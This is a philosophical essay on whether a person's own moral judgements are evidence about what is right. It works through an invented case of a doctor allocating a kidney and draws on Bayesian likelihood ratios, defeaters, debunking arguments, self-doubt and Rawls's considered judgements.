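# Whether an agent's own moral judgements count as evidence about morality

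## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Moral epistemology is the study of whether and how people can know what is right and wrong. Philosophers in this field often reason from people's own moral judgements, which people express by saying that an act was wrong, or by acting as though it were fine. What philosophers can conclude depends on what a judgement is evidence of. If an honest person thinks an act is right, that is evidence about the person. It is harder to say whether it is also evidence about the act, and harder still when nobody asked the person and their judgement has to be inferred from a choice.

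In an invented case, a doctor has one kidney to give and two suitable patients, Ana and Ben. The doctor gives it to Ben. The hospital's log says only "Ben over Ana" and gives no reason. An observer reads both patients' files and concludes that Ana should have had the kidney. It later emerges that Ben is the doctor's friend.

It is tempting to think that the friendship settles everything. It does not, because there are at least four things one might want to know:

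1. What did the doctor judge?
2. Would the doctor endorse that judgement on reflection?
3. Is the judgement evidence of what was right?
4. What does the observer's disagreement show?

What the doctor judged is a psychological fact. The doctor may have thought that Ben ought to have the kidney, may have thought that either patient would do and picked one, or may have thought that Ana ought to have it and given it to Ben anyway. (Philosophers call this last possibility akrasia, acting against one's own judgement of what is best.) The log entry would be the same in every case. We can't tell from the friendship either, since a doctor with a friend on the list might favour the friend, or might take extra care over Ana's file to avoid doing so.

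Whether the doctor would endorse the judgement on reflection is hypothetical, and someone who learns where a judgement came from may stop endorsing it or may continue to. In *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, Lenman (2015) imagines feeling moral unease that someone often cycles to work, then learning that a hypnotist had primed him to feel disgust at the word "often". He would surely drop the judgement, or at least stop endorsing it. Yet he also accepts that humans care about children largely because they are mammals who have few offspring and nurture them, and his own concern for children easily survives this explanation. The doctor, confronted with the friendship, might say "I would never have chosen him otherwise" or "I would have chosen him even if he had been a stranger".

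Even if the doctor stands by the choice, it is still an open question whether Ben should have had the kidney. The answer depends on Ben, Ana and the claims each of them had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that a person can have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide well, and still decide badly and with confidence. Conversely, an experienced doctor might have responded to something real in Ben's condition even if, when pressed for reasons a year later, the doctor cannot find any and gives up the verdict.

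The observer's disagreement has several possible explanations. The observer may have missed something that was visible at the bedside but absent from the files. The two may agree on every medical fact but weigh urgency against expected years of life differently. The doctor may have made an honest mistake, or may have rationalised, which means favouring a conclusion because of something that does not bear on its truth, such as affection for a friend. Neither person's certainty helps us choose among these explanations. Sayre-McCord observes in *Epistemology Moral* (2014) that confidence by itself is not really evidence of moral knowledge, especially when other people are equally confident of the opposite.

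### The people and their judgements

The agent is the person who decides and acts in the case being judged, here the doctor. An observer is someone else who judges what the agent does. These are roles, so a doctor becomes an observer when reading a colleague's log.

A verdict is a judgement that a particular act is right, wrong, permissible or required, such as "Ana should have had it". General judgements, such as "The sickest patient should come first", are not verdicts, though people may hold them more firmly than any verdict.

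A professed judgement is the verdict a person states, to others or to themselves. The doctor professes a judgement by telling an ethics committee that giving the kidney to Ben was right. A bare decision is a choice we know about without knowing the agent's reasons, circumstances or process of thought, such as "Ben over Ana". Either can mislead, because people can profess verdicts they do not hold and make choices that express no verdict.

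A moral intuition is a moral verdict that strikes a person as correct without being inferred from their other beliefs. McMahan, in *Moral Intuition*, treats an intuition as a judgement, typically about a particular problem, act or agent, that does not result from inferential reasoning. Huemer (2005), in *Ethical Intuitionism*, instead treats it as an "initial appearance", which is how a matter seems, before reasoning, to someone who thinks about it. On Huemer's account, it could seem to the observer that Ana should come first even if the observer, for other reasons, does not believe it. Neither account requires an intuition to be quick. Someone might study two thick files for an hour before it strikes them that Ana has the better claim, and this would still be an intuition if they had not inferred it from anything.

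Intuitions in this sense differ from what John Rawls called considered judgements, which people make under conditions favourable to getting them right, such as calm and the absence of a personal stake. Someone who is frightened, or who is the patient's friend, may still have an intuition. A considered judgement, unlike an intuition, may also be the product of a long argument.

### What evidence is

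Evidence is whatever makes a claim more probable. Klenk, in *Change in Moral View*, gives this as the general sense of the word when introducing a volume on moral epistemology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) sets out the usual formal version. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of information. Then

E is evidence for H if and only if P(H | E) > P(H),

where P(H) is the probability of H without taking E into account and P(H | E) is its probability given E. If E lowers the probability of H, it is evidence against H.

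In the kidney case, H might be "giving the kidney to Ben was right" and E "the doctor judged that it was right". Suppose a stranger knows only that both patients were suitable, and puts the probability of H at 0.5. If the stranger then learns what the doctor judged and reasonably raises the probability to 0.6, the judgement is weak evidence for H. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the doctor making that judgement if H were true, divided by the probability if H were false.

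The definition requires little for something to count as evidence, and some philosophers think it requires too little. In Peter Achinstein's example, reported in the encyclopedia, news that the Olympic champion Mark Spitz went for a swim raises the probability that he has just drowned, though hardly anyone would call it evidence of a drowning. The objection has some force as a point about the word "evidence". It matters less for moral judgements, because calling a judgement evidence in this weak sense commits nobody to acting on it.

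Evidence that an act was right is also different from what makes it right. Valencia Pacheco (2023), in *Expressivism and Moral Epistemology*, uses John Broome's example of a nutrition book. The book's statement that spinach is good for me is evidence that I should eat it, but it does not explain why I should. Similarly, the doctor's choice of Ben is at best evidence that he was the right recipient. If he was, that was because of his need, his prospects or the length of his wait, and the doctor's choice added nothing to his claim.

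The encyclopedia separates *indicator evidence*, which reliably goes with what it is evidence of, from *normative evidence*, which gives a particular person reason to believe something. Koplik spots were a reliable sign of measles before any physician knew it, but a person who doesn't know of the connection has no reason to diagnose measles from them. Similarly, the log might be good indicator evidence of which patient had the stronger claim, because this doctor nearly always chooses well, but it provides little normative evidence to a reader who has no idea how well the doctor chooses.

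Another of the encyclopedia's examples resembles the log. A trained meteorologist studies the data and concludes that it will rain. Someone who lacks the data, or the skill to interpret it, has good reason to become more confident of rain, because the meteorologist's conclusion stands in for the data. In the same way, a person who has only the log can treat the doctor's choice as a proxy for the two medical files. But if a second meteorologist has worked through the same data, it is much less clear that she should count her colleague's opinion as further evidence, because she may be counting the data twice. The observer who has read both files is in her position. So the words "Ben over Ana" may be good evidence for a stranger but add little for the observer, though the doctor is equally competent in both cases.

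A defeater is information that removes or reduces the support a piece of evidence gives. Epistemologists distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater weakens or breaks the connection between the evidence and the conclusion, as when a man tells you his name is Fritz and you learn that he is a pathological liar. A rebutting defeater directly supports the opposite conclusion, as when a credible witness tells you that the man's name is Leopold. The doctor's friendship with Ben is an undercutting defeater. It would explain the choice whether or not Ben had the better claim, so it weakens the step from "the doctor chose Ben" to "Ben should have been chosen", but it is no reason to think that Ana should have been chosen. The observer's verdict is such a reason if the observer is competent, which makes it a rebutting defeater. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If it turned out that the doctor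 had worked from anonymous files and did not know which patient was Ben, the log would regain most of its original value as evidence.

### Evidence about a person and evidence about morality

The same log entry bears on two hypotheses. One is that the doctor holds certain moral views, for instance that friends may come first. The other is that those views, or the act they led to, are right. Once we know about the friendship, the choice is better evidence of what the doctor cares about but weaker evidence of who should have had the kidney.

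A similar division runs through discussions of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting judgements and principles to each other until they agree. Lenman, following T. M. Scanlon, explains that the method can be understood as descriptive, a kind of psychology that clarifies what a person thinks, or as deliberative, an attempt to discover the truth about morality. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, as Lenman reports, object that the deliberative use has no credibility unless the starting judgements already have some, because its results depend on them. But if the aim is only to describe the doctor's morality, a terrible judgement is as good a datum as a wise one, provided the doctor really holds it.

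Lenman finds the distinction "a little slippery", and he has a point about the person doing the reflecting. A doctor who asks "what could I live with, having thought it through?" is asking about their own values and also deliberating about how to act. A third party reading a log of the doctor's judgements can easily separate the two questions, because they can work out exactly what the doctor's priorities are and still think them appalling.

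### Three readings of "evidence about morality"

Philosophers seldom speak of evidence for a moral judgement. Valencia Pacheco notes that in ordinary talk people want evidence that someone did something, and then assume that it was wrong. Still, people constantly support moral judgements with other considerations, and they rely on intuitions when they do. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, points out that this reliance does not commit anyone to a particular theory of what morality is. But what a judgement could be evidence of depends on the theory.

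A moral realist holds that there are moral truths independent of how anyone reasons about them, and that good moral reasoning tracks those truths. On this view, evidence about morality works the way spots are evidence of measles. The doctor's judgement counts as evidence if judgements like it tend to match the facts about who should receive a kidney. The realist must explain why they would, since the doctor's upbringing and temperament might explain the judgement just as well without any moral fact. *Making Moral Judgments on Adequate Grounds* (2025) proposes an account on which objective moral facts help explain moral observations.

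A constructivist denies that there is a prior moral reality to track. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, facts about what we believe, desire or choose determine which of our judgements about what to do are correct. The doctor's believing a choice is right does not make it right, because the relevant facts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), concern what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Constructivists hope this keeps moral truth independent of anybody's actual judgement. Christine Korsgaard holds that moral questions have answers "because there are correct procedures for arriving at them". The doctor's judgement is therefore evidence about morality to the extent that it indicates what the correct procedure would yield. On a Kantian view, the procedure tests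 whether the principle behind a choice could hold as a law for everyone, but the log does not record that principle. "Treat the more urgent case" and "treat your friend" would both produce the entry "Ben over Ana".

The word "evidence" is hardest to explain for an expressivist. Schroeder (2009), in *how not to avoid wishful thinking*, describes expressivism as the view that thinking lying is wrong is being in a desire-like state of mind, and involves no ordinary belief about a matter of fact. Lenman, who is sympathetic to expressivism, suggests that his conviction that murder is wrong is roughly an unwillingness to accept any body of rules for his community that permits murder. The doctor's verdict would then be something like an unwillingness to accept rules on which Ben loses out to Ana. It is not obvious what such a state could be evidence of, and Schroeder concludes that expressivists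 may need a better understanding of evidence and justification than they have.

Valencia Pacheco tries to supply one. He proposes that calling something evidence for a moral judgement is itself a moral claim. The speaker endorses making the judgement on that basis, as one more likely to remain stable as people become better informed, more mature and more imaginative. On this view, a consideration that merely tends to cause people to hold a view is not evidence for it, even if the view is true, because what people are usually disposed to think is an arbitrary guide. Someone who treats the doctor's verdict as evidence is thus endorsing reliance on verdicts reached in that way, and has good reason to withdraw the endorsement on learning of the friendship.

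On the expressivist reading, evidence about people is also closer to evidence about morality than a realist could allow. A realist will object that our intuitions might be only our local beliefs, and mistaken. Bernard Williams, whom Lenman quotes with approval, answered that for an inquiry into how *we* are to live, the point of the intuitions is "that they should be ours". His answer is fair if the inquiry is a search for terms on which people can live together. But it gives no special standing to one doctor, since Ana and the observer are among the people who would have to agree to those terms.

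## How can a person's judging an act right be evidence that it is right?

A person's judging an act right is evidence that it is right when the likelihood ratio is greater than 1. With R for "giving the kidney to Ben was right" and J for "the doctor judged that it was right", the ratio is

P(J | R) / P(J | not R).

To use it, express the probability of R as odds, meaning the probability that R is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then

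odds on R after learning J = odds on R before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor would judge "Ben" right 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is not. That judgement is twice as likely if "Ben" is right, so a stranger who began with even odds should move to two to one, a probability of about 0.67. Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose that Ben ought to get the kidney in 100 of 200 such decisions. The doctor favours him in 80 of those and in 40 of the other 100, so 80 of the 120 judgements in his favour are correct.

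Suppose instead that friendship makes the doctor say "Ben" 90% of the time whether or not it is right. The ratio is then 1, so the judgement leaves the odds unchanged and is not evidence. Yet in the cases where Ben deserves the kidney, this doctor is right more often than before (90% against 80%). If we checked only those cases, friendship would seem to have improved the doctor's judgement. We would miss the damage in the other cases, where the doctor now wrongly says "Ben" 90% of the time.

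A stranger seldom knows that a friendship had such a complete effect. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the friendship swayed the doctor in this way and that it made no difference should average the figures for the two cases. The doctor then says "Ben" 85% of the time when that is the right answer and 65% of the time when it is not. The ratio is about 1.3, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.57. So suspecting a bias usually weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it.

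Even with evidence that an act was right, the act may still be more likely wrong than right. If the stranger had good reason beforehand to put the odds that "Ben" was right at one to four, a likelihood ratio of 2 raises them only to one to two. If the ratio is below 1, the judgement is evidence that the act was wrong, as it would be for a doctor who judged "Ben" right more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

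The arithmetic is easy, but we still need a source for the numbers. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, gives the example of a forecaster whose predictions of rain come true 80% of the time. Her prediction is indicator evidence of rain, just as red litmus paper is of acid. Anyone can check a forecast by going outside. But to check the doctor's record, we would have to compare it with somebody's moral judgements, perhaps those of a panel of other doctors, and a sceptic will ask why the panel's judgements are any better.

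### Intuitions as data

W. D. Ross, a British moral philosopher of the early twentieth century, thought that no such check was needed. In passages from 1930 quoted in Eggleston's *Practical Equilibrium* (2010), he held that much of what we call "what we think" about moral questions is something we know, and that we should test moral theories against it. For Ross, asking people to give up their sense of right and wrong because a theory conflicts with it was like asking them to disown their experience of beauty because a theory says that only certain things can be beautiful. On this view, moral convictions are the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of a science.

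Ross claimed more than the argument needs. People hold conflicting moral convictions with equal firmness, so many of the things they take themselves to know must be false, and nobody can know something false. Huemer's weaker principle in *Ethical Intuitionism* is that if something seems to a person to be so, the person has some justification for believing it, unless there is reason to doubt the appearance. Huemer applies this to sight and memory as well as to morality. If it seems to the observer, after reading the two files, that Ana should have had the kidney, the observer has some justification for thinking so without first having to prove that such impressions are reliable.

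Without some default of this kind, it is hard to see how anyone could have a justified belief. If I had to vindicate every way of forming beliefs before using it, I would need another way to vindicate it, and would have to vindicate that one too. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) applies this point to basic rules of inference. He argues that some things must justify our beliefs without having been justified themselves, although later evidence can still defeat them. He compares this with the philosopher James Pryor's view that we may trust our senses unless we have reason to think them unreliable.

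I think the regress argument shows that we have to trust something by default, but it does not show that we should trust moral appearances by default. Many people have had the strong impression that an eclipse was a warning, and few of us would give that impression any weight. Under Huemer's principle, we treat the likelihood ratio for an intuition as greater than 1 until we learn otherwise, and it is fair to ask why we should.

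An intuition may also be worth having for reasons unrelated to its truth. Eggleston proposes that a moral theory can accommodate a person's intuition either by implying it or by approving of the person having it. Act utilitarianism, which says that an act is right if no alternative would produce more well-being, implies that it could sometimes be right to punish an innocent person. A utilitarian might accept this and still be glad that people are appalled by the idea. Similarly, a hospital has reason to want doctors who recoil from letting anyone jump the queue, even if letting someone do so is occasionally right. If a doctor recoils because the hospital selects for that reaction, the reaction is weak evidence about whether letting a particular patient jump the queue would be wrong.

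### The argument from causes

The best-known attack on using intuitions as evidence is based on what causes them. In 2001 the philosopher Joshua Greene and several psychologists and neuroscientists scanned people's brains while they thought about moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you flip a switch that diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. Most people say you should flip it. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people say you should not. Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, reports that the footbridge case engaged brain areas associated with emotion, whereas the switch case engaged areas associated with reasoning.

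Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, thinks this result undermines the practice of testing moral theories against intuitions. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and hurt one another at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Singer suggests that we evolved a quick emotional reaction to such violence, but not to killing someone by flipping a railway switch, which our ancestors never encountered. If that is why we react differently to the two cases, he sees little point in building a moral theory to fit our reactions.

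Tersman points out that the argument can be taken in two ways. Singer might mean that emotion distorts moral judgement, as drink distorts the judgement of a man who reports a UFO. The evidence for this is thin. Some research suggests that gut feelings mislead people in situations unlike those in which they acquired them, so we might trust a mountain guide's hunches on the mountain but not in the Australian bush. But we can check independently whether the guide was right, and it is doubtful that we can do that for a moral verdict. Besides, someone with no feeling for other people might fail to notice which of their interests were at stake. Tersman does think the findings show one way emotion could do harm, by making a verdict hard to question. People who approved of pushing the stranger took longer to answer, much as people are slow to name the colour a word is printed in when the word names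 a different colour. That seems to me a reason to think about the footbridge case for longer, but hardly a reason to ignore the conclusion one reaches. If emotion does distort such verdicts, people who use reflective equilibrium could leave out the affected ones.

Tersman prefers to read Singer as offering a debunking explanation, which accounts for apparent evidence without implying that the claim it supports is true or even likely. His example is the trial of Christer Pettersson for the murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. Palme's widow picked Pettersson out of a line-up, and the trial court convicted him mainly on that basis. It then emerged that she had heard beforehand that the suspect was a homeless alcoholic. Everyone else in the line-up was a police officer, and as a social worker she knew the signs of alcoholism. The appeal court acquitted him. She would probably have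 pointed to Pettersson whether or not he was the killer, so her identification probably had a likelihood ratio close to one. Singer's evolutionary story similarly suggests that we would recoil from pushing the stranger whether or not pushing him was worse than flipping the switch.

Even if this argument works, it does not show that the push and the switch are morally alike. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. He is right, but Tersman objects that this does not settle whether the two cases differ morally. My schooling explains why I believe that the earth is round, but it takes physics to explain why the earth is round. Similarly, evolution may explain why people came to condemn the push, but something else would have to explain any moral difference between the push and the switch.

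Tersman's main reply is that the debunking argument also undermines intuitions Singer wants to keep. These include the intuitions that five deaths are worse than one and that no individual's good matters more than anyone else's "from the point of view of the Universe", in Henry Sidgwick's phrase. Singer regards these as products of reason. But he dismisses common intuitions about suicide and abortion as a Christian inheritance, and Tersman shows that the idea that everyone's good counts equally can just as easily be explained that way. Christianity taught that love should extend beyond family and tribe, which helped it spread through an empire of many peoples. The fact that people reason their way to such beliefs doesn't justify them either. A clever person who believes in angels can reason about how many would fit on the top of a needle, but that gives the rest of us no reason to accept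 the answer.

If debunking works at all, then, it threatens utilitarian intuitions as well as the others. Tersman does not think this refutes the debunking argument. We can use physics to explain how light reflected from a red surface leads me to believe that the surface is red. He doubts that anyone can similarly explain how moral facts affect moral beliefs, and he concludes, with regret, that perhaps no moral belief is justified.

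I think this conclusion depends on too strict a requirement, namely that a judgement is evidence only if the best explanation of it assumes it is true. Suppose the doctor chose Ben because of his test results and the length of his wait. We can explain the choice completely without mentioning rightness. But if those facts also gave Ben the stronger claim, the doctor would have been less likely to choose him had his claim been weaker. The likelihood ratio is then greater than 1, even though rightness itself caused nothing.

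This answer works only for someone who already accepts that test results and waiting times are what matter. If I am wondering whether the length of a patient's wait should count at all, the doctor's choice doesn't help me, because a doctor trained to count it would do so whether or not it should. The argument from causes therefore weakens judgements as evidence for moral principles much more than as evidence for verdicts that apply them. A stranger who shares the doctor's standards can still treat the doctor's judgement as evidence about Ana and Ben.

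### The fact or the judging of it

The evidence discussed so far has been the psychological fact that somebody judged or felt something. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects this picture for evidence in general. He identifies a person's evidence with what the person knows, which is what "E = K" means in the title of his paper *E = K, but what about R?* His example is Holocaust denial. If people's evidence consisted of how things seem to them or what they feel certain of, a sufficiently consistent and blinkered denier might have excellent evidence that the Holocaust never happened, when in fact deniers have no such evidence.

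Good evidence against an act is often a moral fact about it. Suppose I know that it would be wrong to sell a kidney to the highest bidder. If someone proposes a theory on which the sale would be fine, my evidence against the theory is that the sale would be wrong. I could instead cite the fact that the sale *seems* wrong to me, which is harder to deny. But the theory's defender can agree that it seems wrong to me, and this counts only slightly against the theory, whereas the fact that the sale would be wrong refutes it.

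This is a persuasive account of what a person with moral knowledge can rely on. It does not help much with the kidney, since the doctor and the observer may each think they know who should have had it, and at most one of them does. If one of them does know, that person has the better evidence, but saying "I know" will not persuade the other. The objection also does not remove any of a stranger's evidence. The stranger knows that the doctor judged in Ben's favour, so by Williamson's own standard this psychological fact is part of the stranger's evidence. Williamson's point matters for the doctor, who can appeal directly to whatever supported the judgement.

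### Can my own judgement be evidence for me?

Suppose the doctor reads both files and concludes from their contents (E) alone that Ben should have the kidney. The doctor now knows both E and the fact (J) that a competent doctor has judged in Ben's favour, and each seems to favour Ben. A colleague could reasonably treat J as evidence, and the question is whether the doctor can too.

If so, the doctor seems to count the same data twice, like the second meteorologist. Suppose the files alone support odds of three to one for Ben. If the doctor then adds J, with the same likelihood ratio of 2 that it had for the stranger, the odds become six to one, and the probability rises from 0.75 to about 0.86. The doctor has become more confident just by noticing their own conclusion, without learning anything new about either patient.

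Weatherson sets out the possibilities with the help of an idea called screening off. One piece of information screens off another if, once we have the first, learning the second makes no difference. A detective looks for a suspect's fingerprints because they would show that she was at the scene. If the detective already knows that she was there, the fingerprints add nothing to the case against her. Applied to the doctor, there are three options:

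- E and J both count, which is double counting.
- The evidence screens off the judgement, so that P(R | E and J) = P(R | E).
- The judgement screens off the evidence, so that P(R | E and J) = P(R | J).

There is a simple argument that the evidence screens off the judgement. The ratio of 2 was for a stranger who had not seen the files. The doctor has seen them, so the ratio to use for the doctor is the probability of J given E and R, divided by the probability of J given E and not R. If the doctor's judgement was a response only to the files, then given what the files say, the doctor was equally likely to make it whether or not Ben was the right choice, so the ratio is 1.

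Yet Weatherson argues that several influential views in epistemology assume that a judgement screens off the evidence behind it. One is the view that if you and an equally reliable person reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, you should give both conclusions equal weight. If your evidence still counted after you had made your judgement, it could break the tie, so this view requires that the judgement replace the evidence.

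Kelly shows what is wrong with letting the fact that someone has reached a judgement replace the evidence they based it on. Say a person considers a body of evidence and arrives at a confidence of 0.7. If only the fact that they arrived there now matters, then 0.7 is the right level of confidence for them to have. But if they had arrived at 0.6 or 0.8, that would have been right instead. There would be no difference between believing something and believing it rationally, at least until somebody else came along with another opinion. A doctor who misread Ben's file, for example, would be justified in the resulting judgement just because they had reached it.

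Weatherson adds a regress. If J replaces E, the doctor can form a new judgement on the basis of J, and that judgement should replace J, and so on until no evidence is left. One way to stop this is to say that rational people make only judgements that they would still make after learning that they had made them. Weatherson answers with a baseball fan who is slightly overconfident and knows it. When the fan's confidence that a team will win is x, the confidence the evidence supports is

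y = x + sin(2πx)/50.

The formula lowers a fan's confidence from 75% to 73%. If the fan then treats 73% as a fresh judgement, the formula lowers it to 71%, and so on down towards 50%. Only 0%, 50% and 100% are left unchanged. A fan who knows that the home team is much stronger, and that stronger teams usually but not always win, should not have to choose among those three. I think these arguments, together with Kelly's, are decisive against the idea that a judgement replaces its evidence.

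So having judged in Ben's favour gives the doctor no further evidence, provided that E includes everything the doctor was responding to and the doctor has weighed it properly. Neither condition always holds. An experienced doctor may have reacted to something in Ben's appearance without being able to say what it was, and the judgement in his favour would then give the doctor some information not otherwise available. People also make mistakes about what their evidence supports. If I add up a restaurant bill and a friend gets the same total, I have some reason to be more confident, even though the figures on the bill already settled the answer. My own first total can't confirm itself in this way, but adding up the bill again the next morning, without looking at my earlier answer, gives me a partial check.

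### Treating oneself as a thermometer

Mistakes of this sort suggest that I could instead treat my own judgement like a thermometer's reading, which I take as evidence because I think the thermometer is reliable. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether I should think of my own beliefs, and other people's, in this way. In Kelly's version of the comparison, my thermometer reads 68 degrees and yours, which has been just as reliable, reads 72. It would be silly for me to favour 68 because that thermometer is mine. If my convictions are like its readings then, as White observes, it seems I can't reasonably trust them over yours unless I already had reason to think I was more likely than you to be right.

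Sometimes it is plainly sensible to think about oneself like this. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment, then learns from a nurse that she has been awake for 36 hours. She becomes less confident and checks her reasoning. In *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, Christensen (2016) lists emotional ties to other people, along with lack of sleep and alcohol, among the things we know can impair our thinking. Ben's being a friend therefore gives the doctor with the kidney a somewhat similar reason to be less confident and check the reasoning.

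Information of this kind is an unusual defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains, following Christensen, that it is specific to the person it concerns. If a red light is shining on a cloth, nobody who knows about the light should conclude from the cloth's appearance that it is red. But if a doctor is exhausted, her exhaustion gives her a reason to doubt her conclusion without giving one to another doctor who has reached the same conclusion from the same test results. The doctor's friendship with Ben is likewise a reason for the doctor to feel self-doubt, but not for a colleague who has never met Ben, has read the files separately and also thinks he should have had the kidney.

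According to one rule, which the encyclopedia associates with White among others, a self-doubter's confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability they would have expected of themselves before drawing it. The rule explains why the tired doctor should be less sure, but it goes wrong when some people have reasoned better than others. Suppose Anton and Ana (not the patient) draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Anton has reasoned well and Ana badly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. By this rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton's better reasoning does not entitle him to any more confidence than Ana.

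Under a revised rule, both should be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence actually supports, which is Anton's. This gives Anton credit for his reasoning, but Ana cannot follow the rule. She thinks the evidence supports her conclusion, and what she has learned about her reliability doesn't show her that it supports Anton's instead. The rule may well describe what an ideal judge would believe in her place, but it isn't advice she could use.

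Weatherson would dispute even the claim that self-doubt should lower one's confidence. He thinks the tired doctor may keep believing that her prescription is correct, but should check it because doctors have a duty to be careful before doing something that might cause harm. To show that correcting for one's own flaws can lead to the wrong action, he imagines Helen, a doctor twelve hours into a shift, when doctors are typically too cautious. She thinks that a patient probably needs a certain drug, but that tests should first be done to make sure it won't harm him. Weatherson says that if she corrected for this tendency, she would skip the tests and give the drug, which would be terrible medicine.

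I agree about the tests, but I don't think the case shows as much as Weatherson wants. Helen's confidence that the drug is safe could rise from, say, 80% to 85%, and she would still be obliged to order the tests, because a 15% risk of harming someone is far too high when she could rule it out. The case does show that facts about her own tendencies do not cancel the medical evidence, but not that those facts should leave her confidence unchanged. In Christensen's case, it would be very odd for the doctor to learn that she had gone 36 hours without sleep and remain exactly as confident as before.

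Information about my reliability can also raise my confidence. Psychologists compare how confident people are with how often they are right, and find that very confident people tend to be overconfident. Someone who found the opposite pattern in their own record, and was right nine times in ten when only 70% sure, would have good reason to be surer. That reason comes from the record, not from merely having made a judgement. For moral judgements, we again face the problem of finding something to check the record against.

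I can't treat my own judgement entirely as I would a thermometer, because I can check a thermometer without relying on its readings, but I have to use my judgement to check my judgement. Even when I assess a colleague's reliability, I have to go by the colleague's record as it looks to me, counting as errors the cases where I think the colleague was wrong. Some philosophers infer that it is reasonable to trust oneself somewhat more than an equally good judge when the two disagree. One worry about this inference is that my own mistakes may distort my view of the record.

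The encyclopedia's example of a doctor with evidence of being unreliable illustrates the worry. The doctor builds an impressive record by reviewing past decisions and marking as correct each one that still feels correct. This record should not reassure anyone. The doctor had to use some judgement in the review, but could also have used an outside check, such as what happened to the patients. We cannot avoid relying on our own judgement, but it does not follow that our own judgement deserves extra weight.

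*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* also argues that thinking of oneself entirely as an instrument cannot coherently handle a person who is rationally uncertain about what rationality requires. I can use my thermometer's record to decide how much to trust it, because I know how to reason from that record. But if I doubt whether I know how to reason from evidence at all, I also doubt any reasoning from my own poor record to lower confidence.

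### Keeping a belief because one has it

Epistemic conservatism is the view that merely believing something gives a person some reason to go on believing it. It differs from Huemer's principle, which appeals to how things seem, because a belief can persist after it has stopped seeming true. Conservatism has some appeal as a practical rule, since people who reopened every question whenever they thought of it would get little done. For example, a doctor who had already chosen Ben to receive the kidney might keep rereading the files until the kidney was no longer usable.

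The standard objection is that a belief deserves no special weight because it is mine. Christensen and others defend a principle of impartiality, which the encyclopedia states roughly as follows: the mere fact that I believe something should not, in general, count more as a reason for me to believe it than the mere fact that someone else believes it. Suppose the doctor could not say why Ben was the better choice, and knew that an equally capable colleague had preferred Ana and could not say why either. If the doctor's belief counted in its own favour simply because it was the doctor's, the colleague's would too, and each could justifiably hold out against the other merely because the belief was their own.

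I think the objection succeeds against conservatism as a claim about evidence. It does not refute the practical rule, because that rule is about when to stop deliberating. A doctor can sensibly decline to reopen the files without treating the earlier decision as a further argument for Ben.

People can properly rely on a judgement because they once made it in one situation, when they remember the judgement but have forgotten the evidence for it. Suppose that a year later the doctor remembers choosing Ben after reading the files carefully, but has forgotten what was in them. The doctor no longer has E, so E no longer screens off J, and J is now evidence for the doctor much as it always was for a stranger. J has no extra force for being the doctor's own judgement, so a note from an equally careful colleague would be just as good evidence. If the doctor then finds the old log and remembers that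 Ben was a friend, the doctor should ask, as a stranger would, how likely that entry would have been if Ana had had the better claim.

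## Which moral judgements are fit to serve as evidence?

A stranger who wants to rely on the doctor's judgement has no agreed answer to check it against. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed looking instead at who made the judgement and in what circumstances.

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding which competing interests should prevail. He wanted to look for rules of justice the way logicians look for rules of inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a theory. They start from people's judgements about what some evidence shows, look for rules that would produce those judgements, and see whether the rules help with harder cases.

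### The procedure of 1951

Rawls began by describing a competent moral judge. This person has at least normal intelligence and knows how the world ordinarily works and the particular facts of the case. A competent judge is also reasonable, which means following the evidence, looking for reasons on each side, being willing to reconsider, and trying to allow for one's own biases. The judge understands the interests at stake, either from experience or by imagining what they mean to the people who have them, and weighs each interest as if it were the judge's own. For example, a doctor who has never been on dialysis would have to imagine what another year of it would be like for Ana.

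Rawls's description of a competent judge leaves out which verdicts or principles the judge accepts. He wanted to argue that a principle is reasonable because competent judges seem to apply it intuitively, and the argument would be circular if "competent" meant "applies this principle". He also wanted to avoid restricting moral insight to one race, class or institution, which he took to be a mark of ideologies.

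Even competent people judge badly when they are frightened or have something to gain. Rawls therefore set seven conditions that a judgement must meet to count as "considered". The table applies them to the kidney decision.

| Condition | The kidney decision |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than another. | Unknown. Ben's family, or Ana's, might have been able to make trouble for the doctor. |
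| The judge does not stand to gain personally. | Doubtful, because Ben is a friend. |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one. | Two real patients needed one kidney. We don't know how close the choice was. |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side. | Unknown. The doctor may never have spoken to Ana. |
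| The judge feels certain. | Unknown. A doctor who agonised all night would have made the same entry. |
| Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases in the same way. | Unknown. The entry does not describe the patients, so we can't tell which cases are similar. |
| The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. | Unknown. The doctor may have used a formula. |

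The doctor's decision probably fails Rawls's condition about gain. Rawls worded the condition in terms of immediate personal advantage, and the doctor may have gained nothing from Ben's operation. But Rawls included it because fear and partiality get in the way of justice, and favouring a friend is a standard example of partiality. The decision meets one other condition, at least in part. To settle the remaining five, the stranger would have to talk to people at the hospital.

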